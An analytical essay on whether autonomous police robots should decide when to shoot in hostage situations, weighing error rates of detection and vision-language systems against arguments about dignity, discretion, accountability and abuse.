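Baltimore County's public schools, in Maryland, have used a commercial gun detector called Omnilert since 2023. Trained safety staff review each alert and either cancel it or confirm it and call the police, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, aged 16, was sitting outside Kenwood High School after football practice. He told The Banner, a local news outlet, that he had finished a packet of crisps and put the empty bag in his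 pocket.

Omnilert sent an alert about Allen at 7.04 p.m., and reviewers cancelled it within two minutes. At 7.17 the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7.23. Tsui and Sottile reported in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* that police pointed their guns at Allen, who told a television station that they made him kneel and handcuffed him.

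A company spokesperson blamed the light on the bag and other problems with the image. Maryland's Inspector General for Education concluded that the position and angle of Allen's hand had triggered the alert, according to The Banner. Allen was holding something near his hip that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. Some researchers hope to reduce false alarms by having software consider a person's posture along with the object, as in *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025), but if the inspector was right, posture can also mislead the software.

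The inspector found no racial bias because the software detects objects and does not use race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still believes that bias played a part. The inspector's reasoning does not settle the matter, because a detector that receives no information about race could still make more mistakes about objects in dark-skinned hands. Only error rates for different groups would show whether it does.

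The schools had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 per cent of them required a call to the police. This is far worse than the 94 per cent in the laboratory, although the two products are different. The main reason is probably that test sets contain plenty of weapons, while the thousands of cameras in schools almost never film one. When guns are that rare, even a very small error rate produces more false alarms than true ones.

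Human review corrected the machine at Kenwood in about two minutes, but a robot that fired on detection would have left no time for anyone to cancel the alert. The cancellation then did not reach the person who needed it, the same kind of failure as at the Lindt café command post. Fifteen people had received the alert, and anyone who zoomed in on the picture on a phone could miss the text cancelling it. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reported that the school system no longer controls the response once police are involved. On 7 November police searched Parkville High, another of the county's schools, after a second alert and found no weapon, according to the AI Incident Database.

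### Telling two robbers from eighteen hostages

Guns are certainly present at the bank, so false alarms matter less there than in a school. Identifying the robbers is harder. A robot could flag some of the twenty people as robbers by combining clues such as who is holding a gun, wearing a mask or giving orders, and who came in with the robbers on the security footage.

Suppose a machine correctly flags 95 per cent of robbers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of hostages. In robberies with 2 robbers and 18 hostages, it would flag an average of 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 robbers and 18 × 0.05 = 0.9 hostages. Nearly a third of the people it flagged as robbers (0.9 of every 2.8) would be hostages, even though it classified 95 per cent of each group correctly.

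The chance that it wrongly flags nobody is 0.95 multiplied by itself eighteen times, or about 40 per cent, if each hostage's result is independent of the others'. The chance of flagging at least one hostage is therefore about 60 per cent. Reducing the false-flag rate helps a great deal:

| Hostages wrongly flagged | Average wrong flags per robbery | Share of flags that are right | Chance of flagging at least one hostage |
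|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 × 0.05 = 0.9 | 1.9 ÷ 2.8 = 68% | 1 − 0.95¹⁸ = 60% |
| 1% | 18 × 0.01 = 0.18 | 1.9 ÷ 2.08 = 91% | 1 − 0.99¹⁸ = 17% |
| 0.1% | 18 × 0.001 = 0.018 | 1.9 ÷ 1.918 = 99% | 1 − 0.999¹⁸ = 2% |

The last figure would fall below 1 per cent only if the robot wrongly flagged no more than about one hostage in 1,800. People who hear "95 per cent accurate" and assume that 95 per cent of the flags are right commit the base-rate fallacy. *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop* (Adensamer and Klausner, 2021) identifies this fallacy as a general problem with automation in policing.

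A robot could make fewer errors by checking more than once. Dumitru and Spînu's fire and smoke detector applies a series of filters and confirms a detection over several frames before raising an alarm, which reduced false alarms from 52 to 4 per cent. If a robot at the bank had to flag the same person in three frames running, and its errors were independent, the 5 per cent error rate would fall to 0.05³, or one in 8,000. The chance of flagging at least one hostage would fall from 60 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

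The software's errors would not be independent from one frame to the next, though. Checking again removes momentary glitches but not mistakes with a lasting cause. If the software mistakes a cashier for a robber because of her dark jacket, she will still be wearing it in the next frame.

Robbers can also cause mistakes on purpose. They can make hostages swap jackets with them, wear masks or hold unloaded guns, or they can lie down among the hostages. A single order could make ten hostages look like robbers at once. In the extreme case, if all the errors came together, a robot with a 5 per cent error rate would flag no hostages as robbers in nineteen robberies out of twenty and all eighteen in the twentieth. The long-run share of correct flags would still be 68 per cent. But nobody could rely on the 5 per cent figure, because engineers would have measured it on people who were not trying to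 fool the machine.

Software that follows people from one camera to another depends heavily on their clothes. *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification* (Dominguez-Dager, Cazorla and Lepetit, 2026) used recordings of 22 people, about as many as are in the bank, filmed by seven cameras in an office over seven months. The best method's first choice was the right person 76 to 77 per cent of the time within a recording session, but only 47 and 57 per cent of the time in the two tests that spanned different days, when people had changed their clothes.

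The method used two specialist models and added a vision-language model when those two disagreed. Even when the two agreed, they were wrong about a quarter of the time. A second program's agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because both can make the same mistake.

These are difficult tests, and a bank robbery lasts hours rather than months. A system that kept every person in view from the moment the robbers walked in would not have to recognise anyone again. But it would lose track of people if they crossed behind a pillar or a robber smashed the camera.

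The police could also try to rule people out by comparing faces with the bank's staff photographs. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, tested face recognition on computer-generated faces that they had blurred, darkened, turned or reduced in resolution. The software failed to recognise people more often as the pictures got worse, especially with blur and low resolution. False matches were much rarer but peaked when the pictures were close to their original quality, when an investigator is least likely to doubt a match. Error rates were higher for women and for Black people.

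Cuellar and colleagues still considered face recognition more accurate than many traditional forensic methods. At the bank, it might clear most of the cashiers. It could do little to clear customers, because the bank would not have their photographs, and a failed match would not show that someone was a robber.

Identifying a man as a robber, even with perfect accuracy, would not justify shooting him. "Robber" is only a category, in the Geneva Academy's terms, so the machine would still have to establish that he is about to kill someone and that only a shot will stop him.

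### Reading intent and surrender

To judge what a robber means to do, a machine would have microphones for his words and tone, and cameras for his face, hands and posture. A vision-language model could combine these into a description such as "the man in the grey coat is threatening the woman beside him". According to *Confidence Aware SSD Ensemble with Weighted Boxes Fusion for Weapon Detection* (2025), these models were still worse than specialised detectors at locating objects, so a police system might use both.

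These models often draw conclusions that their evidence does not support. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested eight of them with photographs of 1,505 faces and questions about hiring, health care and the law. Many of the questions, such as whether a person was a security threat, could not be answered from the picture, so the right response was "cannot tell". On the legal questions, the models gave the right response 60 per cent of the time on average, and the worst model did so 7 per cent of the time.

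Most of the models were fairly small, and a police robot would see much more than a face. The best model gave the right response to 94 per cent of all the questions, so this failing is not inherent in the technology. The test is still relevant to the bank because a robber's face and build are often the clearest things in view, and they are poor evidence of what he is about to do.

Small differences in instructions can also change a model's descriptions. *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (2026) describes a model that was told to leave out weapons, injuries and similar details unless they were visible. Instead, 91 per cent of its descriptions ended with a statement that there were none, sometimes just after describing a gun. A neutral instruction largely fixed this.

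The same researchers used software to mark threats in speech. It marked 715 lines when their definition of a threat included giving orders, many of them ordinary commands in film dialogue, but only 129 when they limited the definition to threats of violence. The broader definition would also cover a hostage who shouted "Get down!" to a colleague, or a police officer who shouted the same thing.

Who is speaking also matters. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, ran several video systems on 27 recordings from British police body cameras. The best system got fewer than 6 per cent of the words wrong, but it attributed 28 per cent of utterances to the wrong kind of speaker, such as an officer instead of a member of the public. The worst got 48 per cent of the speakers wrong. A machine at the bank could therefore transcribe "I'll kill her" correctly but attribute it to the wrong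 man, or fail to identify the gunman as the person who said "I give up".

Surrender depends partly on posture, and software can recognise raised hands. The movements that come before are harder to interpret. A robber who wants to give up may have to reach for his gun to put it down, and for a moment he looks like a man about to shoot. An officer has the same difficulty, but she can tell him to stop, watch how he responds and change her instructions if he seems confused.

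A robot could give spoken orders too, but the robber might not know how to behave in front of it. In its 2025 report *A Hazard to Human Rights*, Human Rights Watch warned that someone facing a machine might show fear or anxiety, which the machine would read as a threat. It also thought a machine was unlikely ever to interpret people as accurately as a person does, partly because officers can relate to a suspect as a fellow human. The warning about fear is plausible and easy to test with volunteers. The prediction about accuracy is less certain, because current models differ widely on the same questions.

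### Judging whether a killing is seconds away

To judge imminence, the software would have to estimate the probability that a robber will shoot someone in the next few seconds. It might track the direction of his gun, the position of his finger, his distance from the hostage and the sound of his voice, and update the estimate with every video frame.

Existing systems are much better at describing what has already happened. Mustafa and Husain's systems had to detect events such as handcuffing or the use of a Taser and identify when they occurred. The best one scored 63 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed events and false reports. On three recordings full of shouting or crowd noise, the best score was 50. Between 14 and 30 per cent of the events the systems reported had no support in the footage.

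The recordings were a small and unusual sample, mostly from news outlets, and Mustafa and Husain were testing tools for reviewing footage afterwards. Still, these systems had the whole recording to work from when describing what had happened, while a police robot would have to predict what happens next.

They were also slow, taking between 24 and 39 seconds to process each minute of video. Specialised detectors are far faster at some tasks. In Dumitru and Spînu's system, the part that finds weapons works in real time, but the part that recognises actions such as fighting produces a result only about every two seconds. The display keeps showing the last result until a new one arrives. In Henderson, two seconds separated the gunman's death from the shots that killed Joseph Hawatmeh. A robot built the same way could still label a man as an attacker after he had dropped his gun.

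Faster chips would fix the delay, but training would remain a problem. To learn which gestures come before a killing, software needs many examples of robbers who fired and robbers who did not. Few recordings of real hostage killings exist, and actors may behave differently from frightened robbers. When the police shoot a man who is pointing a gun at a hostage, nobody finds out whether he would have fired, so those cases cannot teach the software when shooting was necessary. If engineers label them as imminent threats, the software will learn to imitate the officers, including their mistakes.

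Officers also have to judge imminence without this knowledge, and at the Lindt café they misjudged it for ten minutes. A machine might have detected immediately that the escape at 2.03 and the shot that followed had changed the situation, but it would still have needed a reason to treat them as the start of a killing.

### Choosing something less than a bullet

A robot could carry a loudspeaker, a siren, strobe lights, smoke and an electric-shock weapon as well as a gun. To choose among them, its software would have to predict how this particular robber would react to each, and how quickly. A stun grenade might give officers the second they need, or it might startle him into firing.

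Some experimental evidence suggests that a robot can save lives without shooting anyone. In *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, McClurg and Wagner (2025) asked 150 men, mostly young, to play a school shooter in a virtual copy of Columbine High School, the site of a 1999 massacre. Each had five minutes to shoot as many simulated pupils and staff as he could. Two robots, one on each floor, tried to distract 120 of the men, while the other 30 met no robot.

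McClurg and Wagner varied how the robots approached and what they used. The "aggressive" robots raced to where the software predicted the shooter would be in five seconds, and the "passive" ones followed five metres behind him. Some did nothing except get in the way, some added lights and a siren, and some added smoke as well:

| Robots in the simulation | Average number of victims |
|---|---|
| None | 35.2 |
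| Aggressive, no lights, siren or smoke | 32.1 |
| Aggressive, with lights and siren | 29.2 |
| Passive, with lights, siren and smoke | 24.8 |
| Aggressive, with lights, siren and smoke | 18.8 |

The most disruptive robots reduced the number of victims by 46.6 per cent. Smoke seems to have produced most of the benefit. Adding lights and a siren to the aggressive robots made no statistically significant difference, and neither did approaching aggressively rather than passively when the robots used smoke.

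The simulation made several things easy for the robots. Surveillance cameras gave them the shooter's exact location, their sensors and motors never failed, and they faced only one attacker. He had not encountered the robots before and had no time to learn to ignore or destroy them. McClurg and Wagner did not measure whether the smoke would slow people trying to escape. The men playing the shooter were volunteers rather than real shooters, although earlier research had found that volunteers in this kind of simulation resembled real school shooters in how often and how accurately they fired and how many people they hit.

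The result may not apply to a bank robbery. A robot has no reason to hold back when a school shooter is already firing at everyone, but a robber who has not shot anybody might start shooting if a machine charged at him through smoke. The smoke would also hide the hostages from the police.

The study shows why the tolerable level of error depends on the weapon. A robot that mistakes a cashier for a robber would frighten her if it sounded a siren, but might kill her if it fired a rifle. A 60 per cent chance of flagging at least one hostage could therefore be acceptable for a robot that uses a siren, but not for one that uses a rifle.

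### Predicting where the bullet will go

A machine is well suited to calculating a bullet's path across a room. Depth sensors could measure the distance to the robber and map the people and furniture around him. The software could then check whether anyone was in the line of fire, either in front of the robber or behind him, and block the shot if so. At Stockton, an officer with a rifle recognised that his bullet would go through a robber and into a hostage. A machine could make the same check many times a second, using several cameras.

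A robot would also have fresher information. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second moves 14 centimetres in a tenth of a second and nearly three metres in two seconds. A robot acting on a picture a tenth of a second old could therefore locate a hostage's head much more accurately than an officer acting on a glance two seconds earlier.

The software's predictions get much worse once the bullet hits something. How the bullet breaks up depends on its angle and on what lies under the surface of a table or chair, so the software can at best estimate where the fragments might fly. Katrina Dawson was lying out of the officers' sight when fragments killed her. Software limited to what those officers could see would have marked that part of the floor as empty. To avoid that error, it would need to treat every hidden space as possibly occupied, which might rule out every shot in a crowded bank.

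### Speed, steadiness and no life to defend

A machine has advantages over a frightened officer. A motorized mount holds its gun steady. The machine can monitor every camera at once without tiring, whereas people notice less after a fairly short time watching a bank of screens. It can also record what its sensors received, what its software calculated and when it fired, so that this information doesn't depend on memory.

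A machine's speed could protect a robber as well as a hostage. An officer who fires until she is sure the threat is over may fire several more rounds than necessary. A machine could check the robber between rounds and stop as soon as he let go of his gun, if it could recognise that he had done so. Stopping that soon might have saved Joseph in Henderson.

Fear makes officers fire too early and shoot because their colleagues have. Software has no fear, but many copies of it can make the same mistake together. Adensamer and Klausner distinguish the "retail bias" of one official from the "wholesale bias" of a system that a whole organisation uses. In their example, a caseworker with an odd prejudice deals with about 3,000 people a year, while software with the same prejudice could affect 900,000.

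At Stockton, thirty-two officers fired at the end of the chase, while others judged they had no clear shot. Thirty-two robots running the same software on the same video would probably have all fired or all held their fire. The police could fix a software fault in every robot overnight, which they cannot do with officers, but only after someone had found the fault.

A robot's most important advantage is that it has no life to defend. Officers may shoot a man who is about to kill them, and the officers at Miramar said that they had to return fire. A robot can risk being shot while it waits for a better view, moves between a robber and a hostage, or gets close enough to see whether the gun is a toy. The police could therefore forbid it to fire in its own defence, which would remove one of the most common reasons for shooting and allow it to fire only to protect other people.

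This is a strong argument for sending a robot through the door, but not for letting it decide whom to shoot. A remote-controlled robot also has no life to defend, and its mount is as steady as an autonomous robot's. The officer operating it from the van is out of danger, so she should be less afraid, although she may still be anxious about the hostages. Autonomy makes the robot faster and lets it keep working if its radio link fails. Speed matters most during something like the countdown, when a fraction of a second could decide whether the cashier lives, and much less during the hours before that.

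### Missing information

Some of these failures will probably disappear as the technology improves. Better models should mistake phones for guns less often, work out who is speaking and process video without delay. More varied training images would help them recognize unfamiliar weapons. Error rates measured in 2025 and 2026 are therefore a weak basis for predicting what a police robot could perceive in 2030.

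Other failures would remain even if the software made perfect use of its sensor data. A camera cannot show whether a gun is loaded, whether a backpack contains a bomb or who is crouching behind the counter. The police might learn these things from another sensor or a call from a hostage. Without that information, a better model should estimate its uncertainty more accurately rather than give a more confident answer.

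Robbers also have some control over what the police can learn. If they know a machine looks for guns, they can hide them under their coats, and if it follows faces, they can cover everyone's face. Better perception may make these tricks harder, but it can't replace the information lost when a robber blocks the cameras.

Some of the facts a machine would need do not exist yet when it has to decide. A robber counting down from five may not know whether he will fire, and whether he does may depend on what the negotiator says when the count reaches three. Sensors also cannot record what would have happened if the police had offered him a car or waited another minute. A person cannot know these facts either. The best answer a model could give about the robber's intentions might therefore be "cannot tell", and somebody would still have to decide, then or in advance, whether to allow a shot in that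 case.

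## Must a human decide even if a machine would make fewer mistakes?

Suppose engineers fix most of these failures, and long trials show that a police robot loses fewer hostages than officers do. Some people would then drop their objection to autonomous weapons, because they object only to the mistakes. Heyns called this a pragmatic objection. He objected on principle, holding that a machine should not have the power to decide who dies, even if it chose its targets better than any person could.

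Anyone who takes Heyns's side has to explain why a hostage should face a higher risk of death so that a human can make the decision. Saving lives is a reason to let the machine decide, while dignity, discretion, accountability and the risk of abuse are reasons to keep a person in charge. The arguments for keeping a person in charge were mostly made with war in mind, and some of them change a good deal when applied to a hostage-taking in a bank.

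### Saving lives

The argument for letting a machine decide has three premises. First, the state must plan police operations so that as few people as possible die. Second, fewer people would die if a robot decided for itself when to fire than if officers decided. Third, no arrangement that left the decision to a person would keep deaths as low. If all three are true, the state should let the robot decide.

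The European Court of Human Rights established something close to the first premise in McCann. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, Saxon (2016) argued from this premise that human rights law should require the police to use an autonomous weapon, even one that can kill, if doing so can feasibly reduce the need for lethal force.

Saxon also argued for a limit that protects the suspect. Because a robot has no life to defend, he would allow it to use lethal force only against someone who was an immediate danger to other people close by. At Miramar, this rule would have barred a robot from firing in self-defence, but not from firing to protect the driver. The rule would make less difference in the bank, where eighteen other people are always close by.

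Saxon did not think police should hand the decision to machines. In his view, the machines of 2016 could not make the value judgments that the law requires, and more capable machines should still work with people. He wanted legislatures to decide how much human judgment to give up for speed.

Whether a robot would save lives depends on what one compares it with. In *To Use AI or Not to Use AI?* (2024), Yuval Shany, an Israeli jurist and former member of the UN Human Rights Committee, argued that the comparison should be with real people, who get tired, rely on hunches and sometimes break the law on purpose. He was writing about soldiers, but the point holds for police. Heyns agreed that machines need not be perfect. He proposed a kind of Turing test, in which experts would try to tell from the results of attacks whether a person or a machine had chosen the targets. He still wanted closer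 scrutiny of machines than of the average soldier, much as people expect higher safety standards from airlines than from drivers.

"Fewer mistakes" can also hide a change in who dies. These figures for 1,000 sieges are invented:

| Deaths | Officers decide | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Hostages and bystanders shot by mistake | 30 | 10 |
| Hostages killed because nobody fired in time | 50 | 20 |
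| Robbers shot without need | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 100 | 90 |

The machine does better overall and saves fifty innocent people, but it needlessly kills three times as many robbers. A state could not justify killing a robber needlessly by pointing to a hostage it had saved elsewhere. The second premise therefore has to be stricter than it looks and require the machine to do at least as well for the robbers as for everyone else.

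The third premise is the easiest to overlook. Suppose that officers at the door lose 80 innocent people in those 1,000 sieges, an officer steering a robot from a van loses 40, and an autonomous robot loses 30. Replacing the officers at the door with an autonomous robot saves 50 people, but 40 of them are saved because a robot is there instead of an officer, and only 10 because the robot is autonomous. The argument for autonomy therefore depends on the cases where a person at the controls would react too slowly or choose wrongly.

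Machines may sometimes make fewer mistakes than humans, and Heyns accepted that banning fully autonomous weapons might lead to more deaths. He also accepted that giving up a life-saving technology for something as vague as dignity could look like a betrayal of human rights. He answered that human rights law already rules out some measures that would save lives. States may not torture a prisoner to find a bomb, and there are limits on how far they may use mass surveillance to uncover terrorist plots.

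The comparison with torture only partly works, because torture wrongs the prisoner whoever does it and however carefully they decide. The police may lawfully shoot a robber who is about to kill a cashier, so the dispute is only about who, or what, makes the decision. Heyns needs to show that leaving that decision to a machine wrongs somebody.

### Dignity

He answered that letting a machine decide wrongs the person who is shot. Everyone, including a man whom the police may lawfully kill, has a right to be treated as a unique individual. To respect that right, whoever decides to kill him must understand what a life is worth and consider his particular case. A machine cannot understand what a life is worth, so letting it decide violates his dignity, even if an officer could lawfully have fired the same shot.

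Heyns gave several reasons for requiring a human decision. A machine reduces the person it targets to digital code, and that person has nobody to plead with. Programming the machine also means deciding in advance, and in the abstract, that certain people will die. Heyns compared this with a mandatory death penalty, which many lawyers consider a violation of the right to life because it prevents the judge from considering the individual case. He also drew on the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argued that the law lets people kill only after deliberating. On this view, people cannot give a machine permission to kill without deliberation, because they don't have that permission themselves.

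Human Rights Watch made a similar argument in its 2025 report, which calls the reduction of people to data points "digital dehumanization". Heyns (2016), in *Human rights and the use of autonomous weapons systems*, thought the objections were even stronger in policing than in war. He wrote that police officers have a duty to protect the public, and that human rights law requires more personal judgment from them than humanitarian law requires from soldiers. He concluded that fully autonomous weapons should have "no role to play in law enforcement".

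Critics reply that the robber gains nothing from having a human kill him. A terrified officer firing in half a second may not have thought about the value of his life at all, while the people who programmed the robot may have thought about it for months. Shany and Shereshevsky oppose autonomous weapons on other grounds, but their paper *Programmed to Obey* (2025) found it unclear how a soldier's decision differs morally from that of the people who programmed and deployed a machine. Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) likewise suggested that if killing requires moral reflection, designers and political leaders could do the reflecting, though it admitted that this would be hard to enforce.

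Heyns answered that the way a life ends is part of its meaning, and that knowing a machine might kill them affects people while they are still alive. He pointed out that international law forbids some methods of execution, such as stoning, even where it allows the death penalty. But he acknowledged a weakness in this comparison, which is that a rocket kills in the same way whether a person or a computer launches it.

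Heyns's argument about pleading was stronger. The target of a missile rarely has a chance to appeal to anyone, as he admitted, but a bank robber does. The robber can shout that he wants to give up, ask to speak to his mother, or start crying, and police negotiators depend on such moments. The police could let a negotiator talk to him while a robot controlled the gun, but pleading with her would be pointless if she had no power to stop the robot.

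The dignity argument is usually about the person being targeted, and it is less clear how it protects the cashier. Heyns thought that machines treat incidental casualties as objects even more plainly than they treat their targets. By his argument, it would be wrong for the robot's bullet to kill the cashier. But if the robber kills her while an officer is still deciding whether to shoot, the rule that a human must decide has contributed to her death, and she has gained nothing from the dignity it is meant to protect.

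Suppose that each hostage has a 3 per cent chance of dying if an officer decides when to shoot and a 1 per cent chance if a machine does. With eighteen hostages, the officer's decisions would lead to an average of 0.54 deaths per robbery and the machine's to 0.18, a difference of about one death in every three robberies. If the cashier knew this beforehand, she would have a good reason to choose the machine, and it would be strange to tell her that she must face three times the risk for the sake of her own dignity.

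Arguments from imagined consent deserve suspicion, and the German court refused to assume that airline passengers accept being shot down. But the cashier would be accepting a smaller risk to herself, not giving up her life for others. She might reasonably insist that the robot never shoot through her to save the other seventeen, that somebody be able to stop it if she shouts that the gun is a toy, and that somebody answer to her family if it kills her. Some of these conditions require a person to supervise the machine, but none requires a person to fire every shot.

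She cannot decide this for the robber, because he has his own dignity. But if the machine also made the police less likely to kill him needlessly, he would have the same reason to prefer it. Everyone in the bank might then want the machine to decide, and requiring a human decision on grounds of dignity would mean overriding all their wishes.

Heyns could still say that the decision affects the rest of society. The state kills in its citizens' name, and he thought that they lose some of their own dignity as moral agents if no human being makes the choice. This is a real loss, but it seems too slight to justify letting a cashier die. The dignity argument is a convincing reason not to treat people as mere members of a category, but a much less convincing reason to accept more deaths among people who would rather have the machine decide. For now, though, nobody has figures like these.

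### Discretion

Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky make a different argument, which they call novel. The laws of war permit soldiers to kill legitimate targets but never oblige them to, so a soldier can always hold fire, out of mercy or on a whim. They argue that this freedom is part of the soldier's dignity and gives the person targeted some hope of survival. A machine that fires whenever the law allows would remove both. They conclude that weapons should remain under human control even if machines would follow the law better than people do.

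One of their examples comes from George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War. He once saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but did not feel like it, partly because of the trousers. A machine programmed to shoot enemy soldiers would have fired.

Shany and Shereshevsky's argument depends on a person's ability to choose, not on soldiers being kind. They accept that anger and cruelty can lead soldiers to break the law, and the critic Kevin Jon Heller has pointed out that anyone who credits soldiers with compassion must also count the occasions when they fail to show any. An operator who feels strong pressure to follow a computer's advice can still refuse it, so Shany and Shereshevsky do not extend their objection to software that only recommends targets.

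They do not call for an absolute ban either. They would let other considerations override their argument, particularly if machines dramatically outperformed people and greatly reduced suffering. Anyone who wanted to use such a weapon would first have to make a strong case that the improvement was large enough to outweigh the loss of human choice. They also accept that their argument would weaken if engineers could build a machine that imitated human restraint, although they saw few signs of plans to build one.

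They wrote about war, and said only that choice is "perhaps" central to human rights law as well. The hedge is justified, because the law of war permits far more killing than any particular moment requires, which leaves much room for mercy. The soldier Orwell spared, for example, was threatening nobody as he ran. The police rule is stricter, so an officer who obeys it has very little room for mercy. If she spares the robber when his countdown ends, she risks the cashier's life.

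Officers sometimes hold fire for good reasons. An officer may think that the robber is bluffing, or see him hesitate. But these are judgments about what he will do, and a sufficiently accurate machine could make them too. An officer may also risk her own life rather than kill him. A robot that may not fire in its own defence would always hold fire when only it was at risk.

The police could also program a robot to fire less often than the law allows. Shany mentioned wartime versions of this idea, such as making machines shoot second, check twice, or attack only when no civilian casualties are expected. He and Shereshevsky doubt whether programmed restraint would preserve human choice, since engineers would have scripted it in advance. That is true, but the restraint could still save a robber's life.

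Saxon argued that police officers who leave hard decisions to software lose the chance to develop their own moral judgment, and that this violates their right to freedom of thought, which states may not suspend even in an emergency. He wrote that decisions not to use force often demand the most sophisticated and courageous thinking. He anticipated the objection that nobody has to become a police officer, and answered that society as a whole would lose the ability to reason about such decisions.

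This is hard to accept as a legal claim. A robot does not stop an officer from thinking, and the police should not expose a hostage to extra danger so that officers can practise moral reasoning. Saxon's practical worry is more persuasive. If robots handled the most difficult sieges, officers would have less experience to draw on when a robot broke down halfway through one.

### Accountability

The state must investigate whenever the police kill somebody, even if the killing looks justified. The Minnesota Protocol, a UN manual on investigating suspicious deaths, calls for investigations that are prompt, thorough, independent, impartial and transparent. Saxon noted that courts have derived the duty to investigate from the right to life, and Heyns held that a lack of proper accountability violates that right.

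Heyns and others derived an objection to autonomous weapons from this duty. Somebody must be answerable for an unlawful killing, but it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could control. When a machine decides by itself whom to shoot, nobody controls the decision, so the machine could kill someone unlawfully without anyone being answerable for it. UN News' *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights* quoted Heyns asking who is responsible "if things go wrong" when police use increasingly autonomous weapons.

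Suppose the robot goes into the bank, mistakes the cashier for a robber and shoots her dead. The state is the easiest party to hold responsible. It would have to justify her death as it would any police killing, and blaming the software would not be a defence. Spagnolo (2017), in *Human rights implications of autonomous weapon systems in domestic law enforcement*, argued that the state's duties depend on how autonomous the machine is. If an officer supervising it notices that it is about to endanger someone's life, she must stop it. If nobody is supervising it, the state must constantly check that it is working properly. Spagnolo thought that requiring governments to oversee manufacturers from the earliest stage of design would go too far, but he expected governments to review the weapons they have.

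The commander who sent the robot in could be at fault if she ignored poor test results or did not tell anyone there were hostages inside. But if the tests were excellent and she followed her instructions, she may have done nothing wrong, and neither may the officer who switched the robot on. Serious criminal charges usually require proof that the accused meant to cause harm or was reckless or grossly negligent. Human Rights Watch saw obstacles to convicting operators for the unpredictable actions of a machine they could not understand.

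The family could try to sue the manufacturer, but Human Rights Watch expected legal difficulties there too. Hundreds of engineers may have worked on the software, and one fatal error in thousands of operations does not prove that the product was defective. Heyns observed that jailing or fining the robot would be futile. He also warned that making everyone responsible would in effect leave nobody responsible.

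Defenders of autonomous weapons can answer that investigators would have the robot's logs, and that the state would compensate the family without requiring them to prove that any individual was at fault. The lawyer Rebecca Crootof has proposed a system of "war torts" to deal with the problem in armed conflict, and a similar system could cover police.

Human control has not guaranteed accountability either, which makes this reply stronger. After Beslan, investigators apparently never questioned the commander who had chosen the weapons. In Henderson, police officers killed Joseph Hawatmeh, and his family's constitutional claims failed. An automatic right to compensation would have helped his family more than a right to sue that depended on whether the police had "seized" him.

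Compensation has limits, because a government can treat it as a running cost and carry on as before. Spagnolo quoted a warning from the Geneva talks that users of these weapons would find it "easy and tempting" to blame a technical malfunction. The police could rule out that excuse by appointing a commander to answer for everything the robot does. But it would be unfair to imprison her for a shot she could neither foresee nor prevent. To make her criminally responsible for particular shots, the police would have to give her the power to stop them.

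Logs also have limits. Suppose a log shows that the software estimated a 97 per cent chance that the robber was about to fire. Investigators can see why the robot shot him if the video shows his gun against the cashier's head as he finishes counting down. But if nothing in the video explains the estimate, they have to trust it. Human Rights Watch called the reasoning of some AI systems a "black box" for this reason. Even if the estimates are reliable on average, three of every hundred men with that score would not have fired, and the state has to justify killing this particular man.

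The duty to investigate is therefore a good argument against any machine if people cannot check why it fired, but it does not show that a person must approve every shot. A robot that keeps clear records, reviewed by an independent investigator, might satisfy the duty better than thirty-two officers who cannot remember how many times they fired.

### Abuse

A government that wants to shoot protesters needs people to do the shooting, and some of them may refuse. Robots that choose their own targets would not refuse, so they would make it easier for a government to kill its opponents. On this argument, states should not have such robots at all, even if they would be useful to police in a bank robbery.

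Human Rights Watch warned in 2025 that an abusive government could use autonomous weapons to suppress dissent, and that their mere existence could discourage people from protesting. It quoted Asaro's prediction that the threat of automated violence could help tyrants stay in power without using much actual violence, as fear of the police and the army often does now.

Suppose a government has 500 armed robots. If each one needs its own officer to decide whether to fire, the government needs at least 500 willing officers to use them all at once, and more to work in shifts. Any of them could refuse, warn the protesters or testify later. If the robots decide for themselves, the government might need only a commander and a few technicians. This is a reason to require human decisions specifically, since remote-controlled robots need almost as many cooperative people as rifles do.

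One objection to a ban is that tyrants have never had much trouble finding people to shoot for them, and would ignore it anyway. Another is that engineers could program police robots never to fire at unarmed people. Such robots would refuse every unlawful order to do so, whereas police officers sometimes obey. But a government that owns 500 of these robots can order software without that restriction and install it on all of them overnight, which is much easier than changing the minds of 500 officers.

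Heyns thought that some weapons, such as anti-personnel landmines, have lawful uses but are so easy to misuse that states should ban them altogether. He also imagined a machine that could enter a building, find one particular enemy commander and kill him without harming the civilians around him. He thought this could count as meaningful human control if a person had chosen the target and the machine struck soon afterwards. But he would have been willing to give up even that machine if making it widely available created a significant danger of misuse.

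A robot for bank sieges raises the same problem. The risk of abuse is a reason not to allow the technology, but it does not show that the robot wrongs the robber when it shoots him to save the cashier. The strength of that reason depends on the country. A state with independent courts and a free press can punish misuse, at least for as long as it keeps them. A ban in such states would not bind a dictator, but it could make it harder for him to buy the robots from manufacturers in those states.

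### A machine that never made a mistake

The argument that letting a robot decide would save lives is strongest if the robot fires only when the law allows it, recognises every surrender and never hits the wrong person. An officer who had to approve each shot could then only delay or block a correct one. If she took half a second to approve a shot and a robber killed a cashier in that time, the cashier would have died because the robot had to wait for her approval.

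The argument from discretion would have almost no force in policing, because the robot would kill the robber only when sparing him would lead to someone else's death. Much of the argument from accountability would disappear too, since there would be no unlawful killings to punish. The duty to investigate would remain, because without investigations nobody could know that the robot was still flawless.

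The dignity argument would still apply if the robot made fewer mistakes, since it doesn't depend on mistakes, but accepting it would still mean overruling hostages who preferred the robot. The danger of abuse would also remain, and would probably get worse. The robot would obey the law only as long as its owners wanted it to. If a government ordered it to shoot protest leaders, it would find and kill them just as accurately.

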